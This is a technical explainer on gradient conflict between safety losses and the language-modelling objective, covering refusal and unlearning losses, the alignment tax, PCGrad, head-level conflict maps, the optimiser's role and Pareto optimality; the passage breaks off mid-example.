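# Gradient conflict between safety losses and the language modelling objective

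## How a safety loss is added to the training of a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the model does on some data. Developers who want a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to lack some dangerous knowledge, also train it to lower an extra term, the *safety loss*. Gradient conflict arises when a small step that lowers the safety loss raises the language modelling loss, the one from which the model learned language. Training can then leave the model safer but less able, and later training for ability can reduce the safety it gained.

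### The language modelling loss and one descent step

For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the language modelling loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to the token that in fact came next. A token with probability one half contributes 0.69 to the sum, and a token with probability one in a hundred contributes 4.6, so a few badly predicted tokens can outweigh many good predictions.

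The gradient of a loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter increases and the others stay put. For a model with seven billion parameters the gradient is a list of seven billion numbers. A descent step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

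with $\eta$, the learning rate, setting the length of the step. In practice the training program estimates $g$ from a small batch of text, and most optimisers rescale its entries before the step.

A step taken to reduce one loss also changes every other loss that depends on the same parameters. To first order, a small change $\Delta\theta$ changes a loss with gradient $g$ by the inner product $\langle g, \Delta\theta\rangle$ (the sum of the entrywise products). A descent step on the safety loss therefore changes the language modelling loss by about $-\eta\,\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle$, which is an increase exactly when the inner product is negative.

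### The stages of training

*Pretraining* minimises the language modelling loss over a very large body of text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained the models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. *Supervised fine-tuning* uses the same kind of loss to train the model to reproduce demonstrations of good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

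*Preference optimisation* uses pairs of answers to one prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Its commonest form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\right), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the whole answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen earlier copy of the model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model widens the gap between the two answers beyond the gap in the frozen copy.

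In *reinforcement learning* the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. InstructGPT's reward came from a second network trained to predict human rankings. For reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering, the reward often comes from a simple deterministic check, such as whether a sum is right. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, call this a verifiable reward and describe it as a prevailing method since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

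### Three kinds of safety loss

The general form of training with a safety loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{safe}},$$

with a fixed weight $\lambda$ that sets how much a unit of safety loss counts against a unit of language modelling loss. This is a *weighted sum*, also called scalarisation, and its gradient is $g_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda g_{\mathrm{safe}}$. The first term need not be the pretraining loss. Often it is the same formula applied to whatever the developer is currently teaching, such as worked solutions in mathematics.

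Refusal training acts on the model's outputs. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a data set called DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with the same short passage of "thinking" and a refusal. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes over 1,000 of these examples. The safety loss here is the negative log-probability of the scripted reply, so it has the same form as the language modelling loss. Any conflict between the two losses comes from the training texts, because DirectRefusal trains the model to refuse after a short stock thought, while the reasoning data trains it to work at length before answering.

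A safety loss can also act on activations, the vectors that the network's layers compute on the way from input to output. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, ran a model on 520 harmful prompts, once with a refusal attached and once with a compliant reply. At each layer $\ell$ they took the difference between the two mean activations and scaled it to length one. The result is a *safety direction* $\hat S_\ell$, which separates refusing from complying. While the model then trained on reasoning data, they measured how far its activations $h_\ell$ had moved along that direction from their original position, and penalised the square of the distance:

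$$d_\ell = (h_\ell - h_\ell^{\mathrm{base}})\cdot \hat S_\ell, \qquad L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M} d_\ell^{\,2}.$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the language modelling loss on the reasoning data, $M$ is a chosen set of layers, and the weight $\gamma$, which corresponds to $\lambda$, was 0.5. The penalty's gradient pulls the activations back along one direction per layer. The penalty does not use a target text, and it does not directly penalise movement at right angles to that direction.

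Erasure objectives aim at stored knowledge. Suppose a developer wants a model to lose what it knows about making a nerve agent. The developer gathers documents on the subject (the *forget set*) and ordinary text, including ordinary chemistry, on which behaviour must stay as it was (the *retain set*). The simplest objective is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\text{retain set}) - \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\text{forget set}).$$

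Because of the minus sign, each step makes the forget documents less probable. If the forget and retain sets were identical, their gradients would point in exactly opposite directions. Real forget and retain sets differ, but they share vocabulary and background facts, and the more a model uses the same parameters for both, the closer the gradients come to being opposite.

### The KL penalty and low-rank fine-tuning

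Nearly all of this work uses two techniques that limit how far safety training can move a model. The first, the *KL penalty*, is a loss term that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model. It is the average of $\log\left(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ over answers the model generates, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted this term from the reward at every token, with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward network. A KL term can also be the safety loss itself. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) adds one with a weight of 3 to preserve an already safe model's safe behaviour while it learns a new task.

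The KL penalty may not protect capability well. InstructGPT's performance on several public benchmarks fell during reinforcement learning even with the penalty applied. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the penalty a soft constraint because it discourages drift in general but does not remove the specific components of the update that interfere with older abilities.

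*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) limits the update by freezing each weight matrix $W$ and training only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a square matrix of side 3,584, the width of the seven-billion-parameter model that Zhu and colleagues used, a rank-16 correction has about 115,000 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 12.8 million. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports safety comparable to that of full fine-tuning and reasoning performance close to that of the original model, and finds that rank 1 is enough for the best trade-off between the two. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also favours LoRA, and compares it with full fine-tuning both on safety data alone and on safety data mixed with general instructions. These results hint that some of the capability lost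 in ordinary safety training is unnecessary for safety, because a more restricted update achieves similar safety and loses less capability.

### Joint and sequential training

The weighted sum describes *joint training*, in which both losses are present at each step, so $g_{\mathrm{LM}}$ opposes safety updates that would damage the model's language ability. In *sequential training*, the safety stage starts from an already trained model and minimises the safety loss alone. The language modelling loss may rise during that stage, but this does not affect the updates. Huang and colleagues used sequential training, as do many developers who want to add safety data to a model without repeating its earlier training.

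Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that training on one loss after the other can by itself give a worse combined result. For some data sets, DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning leaves $\lambda L_{\mathrm{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ a constant distance above its best possible value, for every $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, however long each stage runs. The proof uses a simplified model and data built for the purpose, so it shows that a lasting gap is possible but not how common it is. In a toy example from the same paper, some parameters suit both losses, but sequential training moves past them to the optimum of whichever loss came last.

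Joint training takes more memory and time because it computes two different losses at each step. Fernando and colleagues avoid this by choosing one loss at random for each step. They use the preference loss with probability $\lambda$ and the fine-tuning loss otherwise, so the average step is the same as the one the weighted sum would give. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this method beat sequential training by up to 3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues used an earlier form of joint training for InstructGPT, mixing gradients from the pretraining text into reinforcement learning. This greatly reduced the drop in performance on public benchmarks, and human raters liked the answers as much as before.

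Forgetting in a later stage does not prove that the gradients were opposed. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained another eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders. They scored each objective by how much more strongly the model favoured the preferred answers than the untrained model did. The harmlessness score fell from 0.93 to 0.71 after a later helpfulness stage, and the helpfulness score fell from 0.73 to 0.23 in the opposite order. On a second data set, where the safety signal was much stronger, the later helpfulness stage raised the harmlessness score from 14.1 to 16.9. Yet the gradients of the two objectives were close to perpendicular in every setting they measured. They suspect that slower, indirect drift of the parameters explains the changes, but they consider the evidence only suggestive because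 they examined only LoRA parameters.

### Two directions of harm

Safety training can lower capability. InstructGPT, for instance, became less accurate at reading comprehension and translation from French after reinforcement learning. Training a safe model to do something useful can also make it less safe. Huang and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7 per cent of a set of harmful questions. After further training on worked reasoning, which produced the reasoning model s1.1-32B, the figure rose to 60.4 per cent.

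Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0 to 20.3 per cent in the three-billion-parameter model and from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent in the seven-billion-parameter model. They were looking for lower safety with reasoning preserved or improved, and did not find this pattern in a larger Qwen2.5 model or in similar-sized models from Google and Mistral. It remains unclear which models are vulnerable and why. Developers need to protect the language modelling loss during safety training, but later fine-tuning calls for a different safeguard because the safety loss is no longer part of the objective.

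### The alignment tax

The first harm is usually called the *alignment tax*, or safety tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The early idea covered more than a drop in test scores. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an entry on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky contributed to, proposes for debate that a careful project would take at least 50 per cent longer than a reckless one, or two years longer. LessWrong's *alignment tax* page still includes developer time and extra computing power along with lost performance.

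Work on training losses uses the narrow sense. Sun and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{safe}}),$$

the score $\Phi$ of the model before safety training minus its score afterwards. Both the "before" model and the choice of $\Phi$ can change the answer, even its sign. When Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on SafeChain, a safety data set with long trains of thought, its average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks went from 63.4 to 56.3 per cent. That is a tax of seven points against the reasoning model. The chat model from which s1.1-32B descends scored 40.8, and against that model there is no tax at all.

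The measured effect also varies between benchmarks. The same safety training lowered scores by ten points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and by about four on MATH500, another mathematics test. AIME 2024 has only thirty problems, so a ten-point drop amounts to three problems. Askell and colleagues, who steered their models with a long prompt of example conversations and no safety training, found that the prompt made small models worse at writing Python functions but made their two largest models better. It slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of next-word prediction, at every model size, though incidental formatting choices changed the scores far more. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

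## What gradient conflict means and how it is measured

Gradient conflict is a property of a single training step, unlike a benchmark score, which measures the outcome of a whole run. Researchers can compute it from two gradients before taking the step, but the result depends on the data, parameters and optimiser they choose.

### The first-order change in the loss

The estimate $-\eta\,\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle$ for the effect of a plain safety step on the language modelling loss is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion:

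$$L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\mathrm{safe}}) = L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\mathrm{safe}}^{\top} H_{\mathrm{LM}}\, g_{\mathrm{safe}} + \dots$$

Here $H_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes during the step. Halving $\eta$ halves the inner product term and quarters the $H_{\mathrm{LM}}$ term, so for a small enough step the inner product alone determines whether the loss rises or falls. The two gradients conflict when $\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle < 0$. Because the inner product is the same in either order, a small enough gradient step to reduce either loss at those parameters raises the other.

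Take a model with only two parameters, with $g_{\mathrm{LM}} = (1, 2)$ and $g_{\mathrm{safe}} = (1, -3)$. The inner product is $1 - 6 = -5$, and a safety step with $\eta = 0.01$ raises the language modelling loss by about 0.05. If the program instead takes a step on the weighted sum $L_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{safe}}$, the changes are

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{LM}} \approx -\eta\,(5 - 5\lambda), \qquad \Delta L_{\mathrm{safe}} \approx -\eta\,(10\lambda - 5).$$

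Both losses fall for any weight between 0.5 and 1. Conflict therefore means only that a step taken to lower just one loss would raise the other. This is a weaker condition than Pareto stationarity, where no small step lowers both.

Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, tested how well the formula predicts real changes in language models that go on updating some of their weights while in use. They compared the gradient on a chunk of text the model had just written with the gradient on the next passage of a human-written book. Then they applied the update from the model's own text and measured the loss on the book passage. They did this 96 times for each of two model sizes and two training histories. The more opposed the gradients were, the more the update raised the loss on the book passage, with rank correlations between −0.50 and −0.79.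 Neither loss was a safety loss, and the larger model had only 760 million parameters.

### Direction, size and curvature

People often use "conflict" for three different problems, which have different remedies. The first is opposed direction, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle}{\|g_{\mathrm{LM}}\|\,\|g_{\mathrm{safe}}\|}.$$

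The cosine runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1, and equals −0.71 for the vectors above. It has the same sign as the inner product but does not depend on the gradients' lengths, so two pairs of gradients with the same cosine can change the losses by very different amounts.

Gradients can also differ greatly in size. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, measure this with

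$$\Phi = \frac{2\,\|g_{\mathrm{LM}}\|\,\|g_{\mathrm{safe}}\|}{\|g_{\mathrm{LM}}\|^2 + \|g_{\mathrm{safe}}\|^2},$$

which is 1 for equal lengths and about 0.2 when one gradient is ten times as long as the other. In an unweighted sum the longer gradient then sets the direction almost by itself. If the two are perpendicular, the other loss merely falls slowly. If they are opposed, it may rise. Changing $\lambda$ corrects the imbalance without altering either direction.

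Choosing training examples by gradient size alone, without measuring direction, can affect safety. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples chosen from 15,000 harmless instructions. Before this training, 2.1 per cent of attacks on the model succeeded. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, 18.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 12.7 per cent for randomly chosen examples and 5.8 per cent for examples with gradients near the median size. The large gradients came mostly from tasks with very short answers, which don't match the chat model's wordy style.

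Because of curvature, a safety step can raise the language modelling loss even when the gradients do not conflict, if the step is long enough. Let $g_{\mathrm{LM}} = (1, 2)$ and $g_{\mathrm{safe}} = (3, -1)$, so that the inner product is $+1$ and there is no conflict. Suppose the language modelling loss curves upward along the safety step, with a second derivative of 10 with respect to distance. A step with learning rate $\eta = 0.01$ changes the loss by $-0.01 + 0.005$, so the loss falls slightly. With $\eta = 0.05$ the change is $-0.05 + 0.125$, and the loss rises by 0.075. A smaller learning rate fixes this, but a method that removes gradient conflict cannot, because these gradients do not conflict.

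Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does little harm by itself, since the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the sum of the losses. They hypothesise that the damage comes when opposed gradient directions, unequal gradient sizes and high curvature occur together, which they call the "tragic triad". The step then follows the larger gradient, but because of the curvature, that gradient's loss falls less than expected and the other loss rises more. They built a two-parameter problem with a deep, curved valley for each loss, and the Adam optimiser stalled where all three conditions held.

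### The conflicting part of a gradient

The remedy in the same paper, called PCGrad (for "projecting conflicting gradients"), also supplies a precise meaning for "the conflicting part" of a gradient. Yu and colleagues devised it for networks that learn several image or robot-control tasks at once. When $\langle g_i, g_j\rangle < 0$, PCGrad replaces $g_i$ by

$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j,$$

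and otherwise leaves it alone. The subtracted term is the component of $g_i$ that points directly against $g_j$. What remains is perpendicular to $g_j$, so a small step along it leaves the other loss unchanged to first order.

For $g_{\mathrm{LM}} = (1, 2)$ and $g_{\mathrm{safe}} = (1, -3)$ the coefficient is $-5/5 = -1$. The conflicting part of the safety gradient is $(-1, -2)$, and removing it gives

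$$g_{\mathrm{safe}}' = (1, -3) + (1, 2) = (2, -1), \qquad \langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}'\rangle = 2 - 2 = 0.$$

PCGrad treats the other gradient in the same way, giving $g_{\mathrm{LM}}' = (1.5, 0.5)$, and steps along the sum of the two results, $(3.5, -0.5)$. The inner product of this sum with $g_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is 2.5 and with $g_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is 5, so both losses fall. For the plain sum of the original gradients, $(2, -1)$, the inner products are 0 and 5, so the safety loss falls and the language modelling loss does not change.

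Yu and colleagues proved that with two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the summed loss or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposite and projection reduces both to zero. They also proved that one PCGrad step lowers the summed loss at least as much as an ordinary step if $\cos\phi \le -\Phi$, the curvature is high enough and the learning rate is large enough. The worked example fails the first condition, since its cosine is −0.71 and its $\Phi$ is 0.94. The proof therefore favours projection under the conditions of the triad, not whenever the cosine is negative.

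Safety training can apply the first-order condition in one direction only, to protect general ability from the safety update. A benchmark score usually has no gradient, so Sun and colleagues use a differentiable reference loss instead. Protecting this loss protects general ability only to the extent that the loss measures it well.

### Why the sign depends on the batch, the layer and the moment

A gradient estimated from a small batch is noisy. If the two gradients come from independent batches, the noise does not change their inner product on average, but it makes both gradients longer, which pulls the cosine towards zero. If noise accounts for three quarters of the squared length of each gradient, the measured cosine is about a quarter of the true one, and on a single batch it can easily have the wrong sign. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*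 (2026) deals with a similar shrinkage when it compares the gradient from general web text with the gradient from a target corpus, so it also considers how well two independent estimates of the target gradient agree.

Small cosines are also hard to interpret because the size expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or roughly 0.00001 for seven billion parameters. A measured value of −0.01 is therefore far larger in size than expected by chance, and with large gradients it can still mean a real change in loss. Bach and colleagues got near-zero cosines when they compared the gradients of training examples with the direction from the safety-trained parameters back to the pretrained ones. They then limited the comparison to the 1,000 parameters that safety training had changed most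 within a chosen part of the network. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, examples with large gradients then had a somewhat higher cosine with that direction than examples with medium-sized gradients (0.119 against 0.104 in one set of weights), but there was no difference in the middle layers.

Layers can disagree because the inner product over the whole network is a sum of the inner products within each layer:

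$$\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle = \sum_{\ell} \langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}^{(\ell)}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}^{(\ell)}\rangle.$$

The total can be positive even when several layers have negative terms. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, trained models on eight languages and recorded, for each layer, the share of steps at which at least one pair of languages conflicted. Conflict was often concentrated in the early or late layers. When training started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the cosines varied widely and often turned negative, but when it started from a Qwen3 model of the same size, they stayed mostly positive, with occasional sharp drops.

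The sign can also change during training, since both gradients depend on the current parameters. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the gradients on generated and human-written text were almost perpendicular when the model had discarded its earlier updates on its own text, with a mean cosine of about −0.005. The mean was about −0.1 when the model had kept those updates. In the same models, the gradients on two passages of human-written text had a positive mean cosine, so the opposition was not common to all pairs of gradients. A measurement at the start of safety training may therefore be a poor predictor of conflict at the end.

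### A map of conflict across attention heads

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, measured conflict between safety and general ability in much smaller units. Each layer of a language model contains several *attention heads*, components that select which earlier tokens to draw information from. Their method, CAST (conflict-aware sparse tuning), scores every head before safety training begins, using 500 harmful prompts and 500 questions from MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The score multiplies two quantities:

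$$C(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\phi_h}{2}\;\times\;\exp\!\left(\tilde H_{\mathrm{gen}}(h) - \tilde H_{\mathrm{safe}}(h)\right).$$

The first factor is 0 when the two gradients for head $h$ agree, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are opposite. For the second factor, Cai and colleagues switched the head off and recorded how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate changed. They converted these changes to ranks between 0 and 1, $\tilde H_{\mathrm{gen}}$ and $\tilde H_{\mathrm{safe}}$. A head scores high if its gradients are opposed and general ability depends on it more than refusal does.

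High scores were rare and clustered between about the tenth and twenty-fifth layers. Opposed gradients were more common. Converted back to cosines, the averages for the most opposed quarter of heads were −0.26 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.14 in Qwen2.5 7B, and the next quarter averaged just below zero. The map is therefore sparse largely because of the second factor.

To test the map, Cai and colleagues ran the same safety training several times, each time updating a different set of heads and freezing the rest. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, followed by the average share of harmful prompts that the model resisted.

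| Heads updated | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Updating only the lowest-scoring heads preserved 5 to 18 points more ability than updating only the highest-scoring ones, but only 2 to 4 points more than updating a random quarter. Most of the ability recovered relative to full training therefore came from updating fewer heads, with a small additional gain from the choice of heads. On Qwen and Mistral, updating fewer heads also reduced safety somewhat.

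Gradient direction alone predicted the damage poorly. Cai and colleagues divided the heads into four groups by score and correlated each group's score with the MMLU accuracy lost per point of safety gained. When the score used only the gradient factor, the correlations were −0.13 for Llama, 0.52 for Qwen and 0.67 for Mistral. The combined score reached 0.94 or more on all three. But each correlation is computed from only four points, and with so few, 0.94 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

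The map also depends on the data used to build it. When Cai and colleagues used 100 MMLU questions instead of 500, updating the highest-scoring quarter of Qwen's heads gave an average accuracy of 73.9, close to the 74.7 for the lowest-scoring quarter, and improved safety more. When they used mathematics problems instead, updating heads with middling scores gave the best results. They suggest that switching off one head understates its importance for long calculations because other heads can compensate. CAST covers only one of the weight matrices in each head, leaves out the feed-forward layers that hold most of a model's parameters, and keeps its map fixed throughout training.

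When CAST is combined with PCGrad, the effect of projection on safety differs between Llama and Qwen. With all heads updated, PCGrad raised Llama's average accuracy from 36.8 to 59.7 and lowered safety by less than one point. On Qwen, it raised accuracy from 49.9 to 74.1 but lowered safety from 88.7 to 77.0.

### How the optimiser changes the answer

Everything so far assumes that the parameters move along the gradient. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Parameters with large recent gradients therefore take smaller steps relative to their gradients. If the optimiser changes the parameters by $-\eta u$, the language modelling loss changes by about $-\eta\,\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, u\rangle$, and this inner product can differ in sign from $\langle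 g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle$.

Return to $g_{\mathrm{LM}} = (1, 2)$ and $g_{\mathrm{safe}} = (3, -1)$, which agree:

$$\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle = 3 - 2 = 1.$$

Suppose Adam multiplies the first coordinate of the safety step by 0.1 because its gradients have been large, and leaves the second alone. The update is then $u = (0.3, -1)$, and

$$\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, u\rangle = 0.3 - 2 = -1.7.$$

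A safety step that would have helped language modelling now harms it. Adam's first step has the same effect here. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that this step depends only on the sign of each coordinate. In this example, that gives $u = (1, -1)$ and an inner product of −1.

*MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) explains the general reason why rescaling can create or remove a conflict between two losses. With one loss, each term of the inner product is a square times a positive factor, so rescaling can never turn descent into ascent. With two losses, some terms are positive and others negative, and rescaling shifts the balance between them. The tests in *MAdam* cover vision, robotics, physics and medical images, but not language models.

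The most direct counts come from *physics-informed neural networks*, which learn to solve a differential equation by lowering separate losses for the equation and for its boundary and initial conditions. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) used a method called ConFIG to build, at every step, a direction that conflicted with none of the losses, and then checked whether the optimiser's update reintroduced a conflict. Plain gradient descent never did. In the three problems tabulated in the main text, Adam reintroduced a conflict at 13 to 65 per cent of steps. Gradient descent with momentum, which averages past gradients without rescaling them, did so at 51 to 86 per cent, and RMSProp, which rescales, did so at 0 to 25 per cent. The comparison is rough because each optimiser followed its own path through training, but old gradients seem to have contributed more to these conflicts than rescaling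 did.

In *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026) explain the role of momentum. At Adam's usual setting, nine tenths of the running average comes from earlier steps and one tenth from the new gradient. The optimiser can therefore keep following a direction that reduced both losses a few steps ago but no longer reduces one of them. Their method drops the coordinates in which Adam's update and the conflict-free direction have opposite signs, and it improved results by 19 to 28 per cent on three physics problems. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* instead applies projection after the optimiser. When steps started from the same parameters and had equal length, the projected update had a better worst-case change in loss in 93 per cent of comparisons, so shorter steps alone do not explain the benefit.

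Second-order optimisers, which rescale gradients using estimates of curvature, can bring opposed updates into line. Suppose two losses have gradients $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$, with an inner product of −24, and the loss surface curves very sharply along the second coordinate. An optimiser that multiplies that coordinate by 0.02 produces the updates $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, which nearly coincide. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression*, credit this effect for part of the success of SOAP, a second-order optimiser that reached Adam's results in about 70 per cent fewer steps when training image compressors. Yet in the physics experiments of *Gradient-Update Mismatch*, SOAP reintroduced conflict at 14 to 57 per cent of steps. Zhang and Zhu compared the separate updates for the two losses with each other, whereas the physics experiments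 compared the combined update with each loss's raw gradient. The second comparison is the one that predicts whether a loss will rise.

The evidence is thinner for language models. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes one clear case of Adam changing the direction of an update. In a model's output layer, the raw gradients for all the words in the vocabulary sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average word vector where it is. Adam rescales the gradients of rare and common words differently, which makes the average drift. This shows that the update contains something the gradient did not, but the case does not involve two losses. Luo and colleagues used two losses, and predicted the change in loss from the actual update as well as from the cosine. The actual update gave a higher rank correlation in one of their four settings (0.70 against 0.50 in absolute value,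 with overlapping error ranges) and about the same in the others. However, their update was a clipped gradient step, so the result is weak evidence about Adam.

None of these works measures how often Adam turns agreement between a safety loss and the language modelling loss into conflict, or the reverse. Cosines between raw gradients, including those in CAST's map, therefore describe real safety training only to the extent that the optimiser preserves the cosines' signs. Taking the inner product of $g_{\mathrm{LM}}$ with the optimiser's next update avoids this problem and requires only one gradient beyond those safety training already computes.

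## Pareto optimality and the split between intrinsic and avoidable cost

A negative inner product between the two gradients describes only one step of training. Whether a model had to lose language ability to become safe depends on which combinations of the two losses the network can reach. Multi-objective optimisation, the mathematics of minimising several functions at once, has exact terms for describing these combinations.

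### The Pareto front and the gradients on it

Every setting of the parameters gives a point in the plane with coordinates $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{safe}}$. One model *dominates* another if it is no worse on either loss and better on at least one. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other setting of the same network dominates it, and the points for all such models form the *Pareto front*. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) applied these definitions to deep networks that learn several tasks together. The front lies along the lower left edge of the region of reachable points. Choosing between two models on the front requires judging how much language ability a given gain in safety is worth.

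A training program cannot see the whole region. It has only the gradients at the current parameters, and Grasmair (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer*, uses a result called Gordan's theorem to connect those gradients to the front. For any two gradients, exactly one of these statements is true:

- There is a direction $p$ with $\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, p\rangle < 0$ and $\langle g_{\mathrm{safe}}, p\rangle < 0$, so a small step along $p$ lowers both losses.
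- There is a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 with $\alpha\, g_{\mathrm{LM}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\mathrm{safe}} = 0$.

A point with such an $\alpha$ is a *Pareto stationary point*. Every Pareto optimum is Pareto stationary, because otherwise a small step would lead to a model that dominates it. (This assumes an interior point, where the parameters are free to move in any direction.)

When $\alpha$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the equation rearranges to

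$$g_{\mathrm{LM}} = -\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, g_{\mathrm{safe}},$$

so the gradients either point in exactly opposite directions or are both zero. When $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, one gradient is zero by itself. If neither gradient is zero at a Pareto optimum, then, their cosine is −1. A perfectly trained model shows the strongest possible conflict wherever there is a real trade-off. Away from the front, conflict says little about trade-offs: the earlier vectors $(1,2)$ and $(1,-3)$ conflicted, yet some steps lowered both losses.

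Pareto stationary points need not be optimal. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, give a two-parameter problem that shows how large the difference can be:

$$L_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_2 = 20\left[\exp\!\left((\|\theta\|^2 - 1)^2\right) - 1\right].$$

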